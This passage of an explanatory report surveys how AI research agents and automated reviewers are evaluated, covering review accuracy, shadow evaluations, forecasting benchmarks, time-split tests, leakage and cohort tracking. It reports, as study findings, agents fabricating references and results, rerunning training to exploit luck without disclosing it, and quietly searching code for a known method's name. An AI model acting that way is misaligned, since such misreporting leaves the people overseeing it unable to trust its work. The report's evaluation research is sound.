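Human review takes months, so developers of automated research systems often use a language model instead. The reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist combines five AI-written reviews into one decision. They tested it on conference papers from 2025, whose outcomes the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for the NeurIPS committees. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees.

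At a conference with 1,000 submissions and 320 places, such a reviewer would recommend about 266 of the papers that people accepted and 354 of those they rejected. More than half of its recommendations would therefore be for papers that people rejected.

Automated and human reviewers have both scored papers written by FARS, an AI system from the company Analemma, so their judgements can be compared directly. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 short papers without human help, at about $1,120 each. Each paper tests a single hypothesis, and a clear negative result counts as a contribution. An automated reviewer from Stanford gave the papers an average of 5.00 out of 10, the highest of the seven systems compared. Volunteer reviewers scored 140 of the papers and gave an average of 3.23.

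The volunteers gave lower scores on average, but 11.4% of the papers reached the acceptance threshold of 6 with them, compared with only 1.8% with the automated reviewer. This happened because the automated scores clustered around 5, while the volunteers used more of the scale. The 11.4% is less reliable than it seems, because 14 of the 16 papers that reached 6 had only one reviewer. No volunteer gave a score above 6, so a paper with several reviewers needed a 6 from all of them, and only two of 95 such papers received that.

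When a paper had two or three reviewers, they all gave it the same rating 28% of the time. Assigning the same ratings at random would have produced agreement about 22% of the time. The volunteers evidently agreed on little except that most of the papers were weak. They also weren't fully independent, since Analemma recruited them and two belong to the team that built FARS.

Unlike most reviewers, the volunteers had access to the code, logs and raw results. They reported integrity problems, such as invented references or numbers that didn't match the logs, in 39 of the 140 papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such access makes. Three coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. The Stanford reviewer scored the manuscripts, and then the three agents reviewed every paper with its code and logs.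 The researchers also inspected every paper themselves.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that don't match the code or results | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, at 5.42. Its lead over Codex almost disappeared when reviewers also saw the code and logs. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. All three agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, so the fabrication rates may be out of date, but a reviewer who sees only the manuscript would still have trouble detecting fabrication.

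Zhang and colleagues also ran the Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers, half of which ICLR had accepted. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because ICLR used their scores to make its decisions. But a 0.25-point gap is still small given how much the scores vary, since a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

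Reviewers with access to the code may be able to tell whether the authors ran the experiments they describe, but they need to know the research question well to judge whether those experiments were worth running.

### The original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors, who knew the questions as well as anyone, then graded the results as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their answer. Since the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answer online or remember it from training.

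One question was how far people can control the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data given to a tabular model. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, GPU time and $3,000 of model use. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. The authors also found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why the papers still failed:

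- The agents had poor judgement about what a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism of a design by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.
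- They misjudged their resources, and finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

David Africa, one of the authors, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A reviewer who saw only the final paper could not have known that better ideas had come first.

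The agents also had automated reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections made in the study. But it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all about equally. The Stanford reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited these recommendations in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

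The team also gave the question about changing data to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the failures were specific to one system. Codex spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first system had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

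Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and newer models may do better. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Such bias could strongly affect a borderline paper's score, but it probably doesn't explain scores of 1 and 2, because the faults were basic and the automated reviewers had found many of them too.

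Even these authors could judge only part of what makes research last. People chose both questions, so the study didn't test whether an agent can find one worth asking. The authors' own papers were also new, so nobody knew yet whether other researchers would use them. The grades measure how well the agent answered questions that experts considered important in 2026.

### Judging untested ideas

Developers also need judges for ideas that nobody has tested yet. The survey by Bao and colleagues reports that when scientists and LLM judges rated AI-generated hypotheses from 1 to 9, the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings, but the LLMs rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the LLMs to use the extremes of the scale increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

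The judges also scored AI-generated hypotheses higher for novelty than the scientists' own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36 respectively, and DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20. The scientists' ratings did not support this difference. When the judges compared two hypotheses directly, their choices matched the scientists' 53% to 61% of the time, and changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

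Scientists' opinions are a better standard, but they are biased towards safe ideas. An extra point for a hypothesis's likelihood of being true raised a scientist's willingness to pursue it by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on these preferences predicted them up to 27% better than the leading judges did. A laboratory that used such a model to choose projects would presumably favour safe ideas too, even though highly novel papers are more likely to become big hits in the long run.

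### Forecasting one's own experiments

Researchers have to judge ideas to decide what to do next, and the results soon show whether their forecasts were right. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) tested this ability in six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model read recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. It set a threshold for success for each experiment and estimated the chance of reaching it. It also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, for at most 45 minutes each on one processor.

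Three language models audited the results, and two further AI checks assessed novelty. By these assessments, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models that proposed the experiments were less good at choosing among them. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it did so more often than the experiment they had written down first.

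The model's forecasts of success were better than assuming the average success rate for every experiment. A fresh copy of the model, given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the first copy's extra reading and searching made no measurable difference to its forecasts.

Whether a forecast proves correct also depends on the threshold the model sets. In one case, four proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but one proposal counted as a failure because it required a difference of 8 percentage points, while the others required 5. Forecasting accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of scientific judgement. The ratings of value have a different weakness in that they come from language models, two of which were also being tested.

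*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' choices against recorded outcomes instead of anyone's opinion of value. It searches records of AI agents doing software and machine-learning tasks for forks, points where an agent could go in two directions and the rest of the record shows which was better. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that split, with one succeeding and the other failing. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent took a wrong direction and later corrected itself. A model sees the record up to the fork and chooses a direction.

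The resulting test, Taste-Bench, has 502 such questions. As in the main test of Scientific Judge, a model must answer correctly with the options in both orders to get a question right, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the 14 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

The researchers also sorted the questions by when the deciding evidence appears. In the easiest group, the record already contains a fact that rules out one option. In the next, hints in the record are enough to infer the answer. In the third, the first observation after the fork settles it, and in the hardest, the answer becomes clear only after more work. The models averaged 62.3% on the easiest group and 21.0% on the hardest, which is slightly below chance.

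Thinking for longer didn't help. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting lowered its score by 0.2 points, and the settings made no clear difference even on the hardest questions. This suggests that the models lacked information that only the later work would supply. Luck may also play a part, since a good choice can still turn out badly. However, Pan and colleagues kept only forks where the outcome seemed to follow clearly from the choice.

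Even the longest of these horizons falls within a single run. If models do no better than chance when the answer depends on the rest of a run, they are unlikely to easily foresee what other people will do with a result over five years. But the researchers improved a model's choices on new tasks by training it on the reasoning of another model that knew the right answers. This kind of judgement can therefore improve with feedback, which arrives quickly within a run.

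### Review scores and later citations

These studies compare judges' assessments with those of other judges, or with results that arrive within days. FARS and the agents in the shadow evaluations wrote their papers in 2026, so nobody can yet compare reviews of those papers with several years of uptake. Researchers have made that comparison only for papers written by people, mostly using citations to measure uptake.

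Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked back at the 2014 NeurIPS conference. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later impact for accepted papers, but they did find one for 680 rejected papers that they traced to other venues. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlations as 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones.

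Some of this difference arises because correlations are weaker when scores span a narrow range, as they do among accepted papers. Under the normal model, if scores and citations had a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions and the conference accepted the top quarter, the correlation would be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers is even lower, so reviewers may find the best papers especially hard to rank.

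Disagreement between reviewers also limits how well their scores can predict lasting value, but not enough to explain correlations this low. In 2014, as in 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees, and the two committees' scores had a correlation of about 0.55. If the committees' errors were independent, the correlation between either committee's scores and lasting value could be at most √0.55, about 0.74.

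*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared human and LLM review scores with papers' citations after five years. Nine open-weight models reviewed the full texts of papers whose human reviews were public. Human scores correlated with citations at 0.14, and scores from the best model, gpt-oss-120b, at 0.21. In random pairs of one paper from the top 1% for citations and one from the rest, human scores ranked the more cited paper higher about 57% of the time, and the model's scores about 60%. The models did this even though they inflated their ratings by 3 to 5 points on a ten-point scale.

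Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared several ways of getting a score from a language model, using 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The best method was to have the model rate five papers together, but people did better than the models.

| Study and papers | Citations counted | Correlation for human scores | Correlation for best LLM method |
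|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence, accepted | By about 2021 | 0.05 | Not tested |
| Cortes and Lawrence, rejected | By about 2021 | 0.22 | Not tested |
| Akella and colleagues | Over 5 years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Huang and Zhou, all | Over 17 months | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Huang and Zhou, accepted | Over 17 months | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Huang and Zhou, rejected | Over 17 months | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Reviewers at a real conference would probably do worse than the human correlation of 0.57 suggests. Huang and Zhou chose papers from across the whole range of scores, and a wide range strengthens a correlation. The effect can be large. The best LLM method had a correlation of 0.42 with reviewers' scores in their full sample of 232 papers, but the highest across all 11,513 submissions with scores was 0.20. Seventeen months is also a short time, and reviewers and early readers may simply like the same fashionable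 topics.

Four of the five LLM methods could tell likely acceptances from likely rejections but couldn't rank the accepted papers by later citations. The fifth, which rated papers in groups of five, predicted citations even after the researchers controlled for the human scores. If this holds up in a larger sample, a model could add to what reviewers already see. Researchers can also train a model directly on citations, as Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *ReviewGuard*.

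Both human and model reviewers may undervalue disruptive papers, a more serious problem that citations may hide. Akella and colleagues also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. More disruptive papers tended to get slightly lower scores from people (a correlation of −0.09) and lower scores from the model that best predicted citations (−0.21). A laboratory that replaced its human reviewers with this model might therefore pick more papers that become highly cited but fewer that change a field's direction.

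The model's small advantage in predicting citations may not be foresight either. A paper with five years of citations came out long before anyone trained gpt-oss-120b, so the training data could have included later papers that praised it, built on it or used its name as a standard term. The human reviewers scored it before any of those papers existed.

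## Testing systems against a past whose outcome is known

Old papers are good for testing an AI system because their uptake is already on record, but only if the system doesn't know how they turned out.

A time-split evaluation gives a system only the information available before a past date and scores it by what happened afterwards. An evaluator could let a system read papers from before December 2021, ask it for research ideas, and compare those ideas with what scientists published and cited over the next five years. The test might take only an afternoon because the outcome is already known. Investors test trading strategies on old prices in the same way.

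The model inside the system must also have been trained only on data from before the chosen date. By December 2026, a model whose training data end in December 2025 can be tested on at most one year of unseen outcomes. A five-year test on unseen outcomes would need a model whose data end in 2021, which is far too weak to represent current systems. Evaluators who want both a current model and a long window have to risk that some of the outcomes were in its training data.

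### Scoring ideas by the papers that followed

In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) set the cutoff date at June 2023. Two systems, both running on Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each proposed 100 ideas across ten AI topics. One started each idea from a published paper, searched the earlier literature, picked an open problem and proposed a method. The other received only the topic's name. Jiang then collected 27,589 papers on these topics from the following 30 months.

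The scoring has four steps:

1. A program turns each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
2. For each idea, it finds the 20 most similar papers and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96 out of 1.
3. Each of these papers gets an impact score of 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v. Here c is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most cited gets 1. v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it didn't.
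4. The idea gets the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

| Measure | With literature search | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Ideas that match a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Matching papers per idea | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| LLM judge's overall rating (out of 10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| LLM judge's novelty rating (out of 10) | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The LLM judge's overall ratings hardly differed between the systems, but the system with literature search had a HindSight score 2.5 times that of the other. Most of that gap comes from how many ideas had any match. Among matched ideas, the averages work out at about 0.37 and 0.28, and the system with literature search also had more matches from which to take the highest score. The result is good evidence that reading the literature leads to ideas that look more like later papers, but much weaker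 evidence that those ideas were more important.

The formula also gives a lot of weight to conferences. If the most cited paper had 10,000 citations, a conference paper with 50 would score 0.403, while a paper with 6,000 that appeared elsewhere would score only 0.36. The median idea from the system with literature search scored exactly 0.403, so its best match was almost certainly a conference paper with far fewer citations than the most cited paper. Much of the score therefore depends on reviewers' early opinion, despite the 30-month window.

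### What a match with a later paper shows

Among the ideas from the system with literature search, those the judge rated as more novel tended to get lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). For the other system the correlation was −0.14, which could be chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to one idea, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, but it matched no later paper, and Jiang considers it too broad to publish.

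However, a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same negative correlation. The HindSight score is higher for ideas that resemble work published within 30 months, and a truly novel idea is less likely to resemble anything published that soon. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias and considers it a reasonable tradeoff for measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends. It is a serious drawback for anyone looking for lasting work, because highly novel papers have tended to start slowly and then become big hits more often than ordinary ones.

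Similar texts don't always share the same idea. On the scale Jiang used, most pairs of AI texts score between 0.91 and 0.98, so the threshold has to separate shared ideas from shared topics within that narrow range. With a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched something, and the better system's score was only 1.1 times as high as the other's. At 0.965, it was 3.8 times as high. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the systems well, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

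As a simple control, Jiang could run the papers that served as starting points through the same matching procedure. If they also scored about 0.3, the system might have done little more than stay close to its source.

Two details of the design may also have let in knowledge of the future. Jiang chose topics on which at least 100 papers appeared after June 2023, so the topic names were clues to what would grow. And Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023, so they could have included papers from the first six months of the test window. Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin, but they have the opposite effect. Jiang's example of a success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a way of steering image generators that came out in August 2023 and has 1,397 citations. The model's training data may have included it. Both systems used the same model, though, so the training data alone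 don't explain the gap between them.

### Forecasting what a field studies next

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) matched ideas to papers more carefully. They ran 624 tests, one for each combination of 52 machine learning topics and 12 monthly dates from July 2024 to June 2025. In each test, a model received information drawn from earlier papers on the topic and wrote up to five ideas, which the researchers compared with papers from roughly the next three months.

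Text similarity was used only to select ten candidate papers for each idea. An LLM judge then read each candidate's abstract and scored it from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: having the same problem, using the same method and carrying out the specific idea. A match needed at least 5 points on the first two combined and at least 2 on the third. This scoring could separate papers that a comparison of word patterns could easily confuse. For example, one forecast described an automated search for ways to break a chatbot's safety rules over several messages, with planned tactics. The judge counted a paper whose system chose among seven known attacks as a match, but not one whose system discovered its own strategies.

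Given 20 recent abstracts, GPT-4.1 produced at least one matching idea out of five in 49% of the tests, compared with 76% when given a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers instead. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, reached 95% with such summaries.

The small model's forecasts were also vaguer. Another model rated how general each forecast was, from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers. With summaries, GPT-4.1's forecasts averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 6.5. Across the models rated, about 21% of the most specific forecasts matched a paper, compared with 41% of the most general ones. If five forecasts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one match is 68% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher, so vagueness alone could plausibly make a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B kept its lead under a stricter matching rule, but a vague forecast can still fit one particular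 paper closely. Li and colleagues conclude that they can't say how much of the lead comes from foresight.

People also find the matching difficult. In an earlier part of the project, eight annotators judged whether ideas and papers matched, and their agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better judge model wouldn't solve this, because researchers don't share a clear standard for when two ideas are the same.

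The short window limits what the forecasts can show about long-term value. A paper that appears within three months was probably well under way on the day of the forecast, so a model can succeed by detecting what people are already doing. The benchmark also gives a match the same credit whether thousands of people later used the paper or nobody did.

### Rediscovering published findings

In a rediscovery test, the evaluator gives a system a question that people have already answered, hides the answer and checks whether the system reaches it. If the original result has proved valuable, the evaluator can credit the system with reaching a valuable result, and doesn't have to decide which later paper an idea resembles.

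In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 30 such tasks from papers on how language models behave and another ten from other areas of machine learning. In one task, taken from a well-known paper on long inputs, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where in the input the relevant information appears. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. The agent receives the question and the data but has to design and run its own experiments. In PaperBench, by contrast, the system can read the methods it has to reproduce.

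A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compares them. If two of the agent's four claims are right, and they cover two of the paper's five findings, its precision is 50% and its recall is 40%, which combine to an F1 score of 44. The best agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7. Most of these runs were done in August 2025, so the scores are for models that are now old.

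The agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment, with a top score of 91.7 on the task about long inputs. They did badly when they needed a careful control. In a study of racial bias in medical advice, the original researchers removed every hint of race from patients' notes, added back one label at a time and compared the model's predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other hints of race. Two of the four agents scored zero on this task in every run.

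An agent could also find something true that the original authors missed, and the scoring would count it as an error. Wang and colleagues found that between 4.5% and 10.9% of the claims marked wrong were plausible alternatives, while most of the others contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question. The rule therefore probably had little effect on these agents' scores, but it would matter more for a system good enough to improve on the papers.

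The test also relies on fairly recent judgments of value. Wang and colleagues chose papers from leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 and treated acceptance as a sign of impact. Some of these papers have since become influential, but for others the main evidence of value is still that reviewers liked them.

### Epoch AI's test with a recent method

The research group Epoch AI made the task harder in October 2026 by testing whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Owen (2026) reports the test in full in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise it under the same title. The human method was SDPO, published that January in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on code gives a model only a score for each attempt, although a failed program often also produces an error message. SDPO shows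 the model this kind of feedback and uses the predictions it then makes to train the version that hasn't seen the feedback. The model learns which parts of an answer to change, without a stronger model as a teacher.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong older method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Neither had seen the paper on SDPO, a newer method. An agent's grade is the share of SDPO's improvement over the older method that it achieved, so if the older method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

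Sol's method reached 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Sol and Fable 5 had also both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and left out gains from lucky reruns, Sol reached 15%. Owen's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, effectively no improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats.

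This design has an advantage over matching ideas to papers because it scores performance, so an agent could get full marks with a method that looks nothing like SDPO, or even outperform SDPO. But people chose the problem and the metric.

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had come out with knowledge of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method and searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but never mentioned it in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that the agents had trouble both thinking of a good idea and implementing it.

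The task therefore worked as a test of invention for less than a year. Epoch can keep replacing SDPO with newer methods, but methods that new have hardly any record of long-term value. ICML, a leading conference, accepted *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* as a poster in 2026. In July, *Denser ≠ Better* reported that models trained with SDPO on one task after another forgot earlier tasks much more than models trained with GRPO, a common alternative. SDPO may still turn out to be important, but the agents were competing with a benchmark gain rather than a contribution that had lasted.

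### How the future leaks into the test

Leakage occurs when information from after the chosen date reaches the system. Evaluators can prevent some of it fairly well by blocking the web and restricting a search tool to old papers, although an old paper may have an abstract that its authors revised later. They have much less control over what the model learned in training.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states formally that a model's test text must be statistically independent of its training text. Otherwise, leakage adds a term to the measured error. Suppose a model memorized 30% of later developments during training and can predict 10% of the rest. It will get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, right. A newer model that predicts equally well but memorized 60% will get 64%. Ranking the two by score would mostly show which one had more recent training data.

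Researchers have tried several ways to detect leakage:

- Ask about later papers directly. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten later papers each and asked for the contents. Ten papers can reveal heavy memorisation but not rule out a little. A model may also use something it has read without being able to recall it from a title.
- Look for names. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something released after the date that the model could not have made up independently. This avoids punishing a good guess, but misses a model that remembers a method and describes it in its own words.
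- Compare tasks from before and after a model's training data end. Wang and colleagues did this at each level of difficulty. On medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 44.5 for earlier papers and 23.1 for later ones, but on hard tasks it scored 22.6 and 31.0. With five to seven papers in each of these groups, such differences could easily be chance.
- Compare older and newer models. On a test against papers from 2026, *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that models released in 2025 scored 26% at matching human researchers' ideas, while models released in 2026 scored 14%. If memory were the main influence, the newer models should have done better.

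These checks can catch obvious cases, but passing them doesn't show that a model's training data contained nothing about the outcome. The date when the training data end may also be uncertain. Mule and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. They note that the developer of their main model, Qwen3, has not published when its training data end. They argue that memorization would help little, because the model would have to reconstruct a comparison between two papers, not just recall one. They also got good predictions from Llama 3.1, whose training data end in December 2023, for benchmark results from 2024 onwards.

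*IdeaTaste* recommends testing each new model only on papers published after its training data end. This removes the problem for a while but brings back the wait, since if the training data end in 2026, the test papers' five-year outcomes won't be known until 2031.

### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one such model, released in April and trained on text that ends in 1930. It has 13 billion parameters and, according to the project's page, talkie-lm, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English. The team also trained a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. Comparing the two on a time-split test could give a rough idea of how much hindsight adds, although some of the difference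 could come from the lower quality of old scanned text.

Even a date filter can let later information through. AI Beat (2026) reports that talkie has some information about the Second World War, probably because later text slipped past the filter. The stage that turns a model into a chatbot can also introduce modern knowledge. Talkie's developers took its example conversations from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used a language model's judgements to improve its answers. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* applies the date limit to both the initial training and the chatbot stage, and screens the example instructions for subjects that became important only after 1999.

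*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces the model TypewriterLM, offers a way to check such models for leakage using 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how surprising each event is to a model and whether the model can recall it. The recall test works only if the model can reliably recall events from its own period. A model that recalls 60% of earlier events and 2% of later ones probably has little leakage, but one that recalls 3% and 2% may just have poor recall overall.

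An early training cutoff leaves a long period of known results to test a model against. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few results have more secure long-term value. But there is much less old text than modern text. Talkie's developers estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model on a par with GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Such a model would be far weaker than the ones in current research systems, and a model that has never seen a computer program can't run experiments in Python. Deriving general relativity would be an extraordinary success, but failing to do so would be very weak evidence about the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra.

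A cutoff around 2015 would be a better compromise for machine learning, because it would leave over ten years of outcomes and still let the model learn modern programming. But each new cutoff requires another expensive training run, and the test would still evaluate a specially built model rather than the one a developer wants to evaluate.

### Ideas that nobody pursued

Suppose 20 of a system's 100 ideas match no later paper. HindSight gives all 20 a score of zero, even if they are brilliant ideas that everyone overlooked. It would also give them zero if researchers were going to discover them in 2029, because the window closed in 2025.

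The ideas that match later papers may be the ones researchers least needed the system to produce. The average idea from Jiang's better system matched nine later papers. If those matches are real, several groups had much the same idea without the system's help, and the system would only have reached it a little sooner. A score that rises with the number of people who found an idea may therefore mislead a researcher who wants a system to add something people would not have found anyway.

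Evaluators could partly test whether a system can recognise overlooked ideas by using work that people ignored at first. If a model trained only on text up to 2002 picked out long short-term memory from thousands of other methods, it would have recognised a method whose value most researchers at the time had missed. A fair test would need many such cases, mixed with papers that looked equally promising but never proved useful, so that a system couldn't succeed by recommending every neglected paper.

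An evaluator can include long short-term memory in a test because people eventually saw its value. An idea that nobody has tried has no known outcome, so someone has to carry it out and see what happens.

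## Following research for several years

In cohort tracking, evaluators record a group of research outputs when they appear, then measure how much others use them at set later dates, much as medical researchers follow a group of patients.

### Designing a cohort

Evaluators would start by registering everything a system produces, with its code, logs, cost and immediate scores. They would also have to register failed and abandoned runs. If a system makes 200 attempts, its developer publishes the ten best papers, and two of those prove important, the success rate is 20% of published papers but 1% of all attempts.

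Recording the cost of each paper also lets us compare the cost per hit. The AI system FARS spent about $1,120 on each paper. If one in 200 such papers became a hit, each hit would cost $224,000. A human team that spent $100,000 per paper and had a hit rate of 1% would pay $10 million per hit. The AI system's hits would cost much less, but its hit rate would be half as high, so readers would have to get through twice as many papers to find each hit.

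An independent group then matches each output to human work from the same field and month. Citation counts differ greatly between fields. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) reports that five years after publication, 25% of papers at ICRA, a robotics conference, had fewer than five citations, while 22% of papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference, had more than 100. The match should use only facts available at release. If evaluators also matched papers by the journal that later accepted them, they would remove part of the difference they want to measure.

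Purely human work is also getting harder to find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. The register should therefore record how much AI the human authors used. Comparing all of a system's runs with finished human papers would also be unfair, because people rarely publish their failures. Evaluators could recruit human teams that register their projects at the start. A cheaper option would be to screen the system's papers the same way as human papers and report the failed runs separately.

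Evaluators should choose the outcomes and dates before they see any results. Measuring five outcomes at three dates gives 15 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Evaluators should therefore choose one comparison as the main one.

| Time after release | What to measure | What it can show |
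|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Reuse of code and data, first citations, results of replications | Whether anyone noticed the work and whether it holds up |
| 3 years | Citations, extensions by other groups, continued use of the code | Uptake of most work, though it is early for highly novel papers |
| 5 years | Share of papers in the top 1% for citations, adoption, expert opinion | The main comparison |

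*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) covers 2,088 papers. Most were first cited 9 to 12 months after publication, and few reached their peak in citations within five years. Counting citations before the first year is over would therefore reveal little. Citations also need to be counted over the same length of time after each paper's release, as in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026).

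Readers may treat a paper differently if they know an AI system wrote it. Graders and replicators can work from copies without names, but publishing rules require authors to disclose AI use to the public. Evaluators could still estimate the effect of this disclosure by randomly assigning it to the first page of some papers and the end of others.

Independent groups should then try to replicate a random sample. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) warns that developers who evaluate their own systems may choose flattering metrics and cases. Its example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers first reported making 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets. Other scientists questioned what the products were and whether they were new. According to a later correction, the compounds were new to the platform that predicted them, but not necessarily to science.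 The correction retained 40 syntheses, of which 36 were confirmed and four were inconclusive.

Evaluators should also count uptake separately for people, other developers' AI systems, and the same developer's systems. If a system writes 1,000 papers a month and each cites ten of its earlier ones, its papers will average about ten citations even with no outside readers. Use by other developers' systems is better evidence, and it could become the main kind of uptake if AI systems do most research.

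The first two are hard to separate because people also write with AI. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, studied 71,133 authors and found a gap in reference reuse linked to signs of AI in their writing. The gap grew from 3.24 percentage points before 2023 to 7.95 in 2025–2026. A citation from a human author may therefore partly reflect how that author uses AI.

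### How many papers it takes

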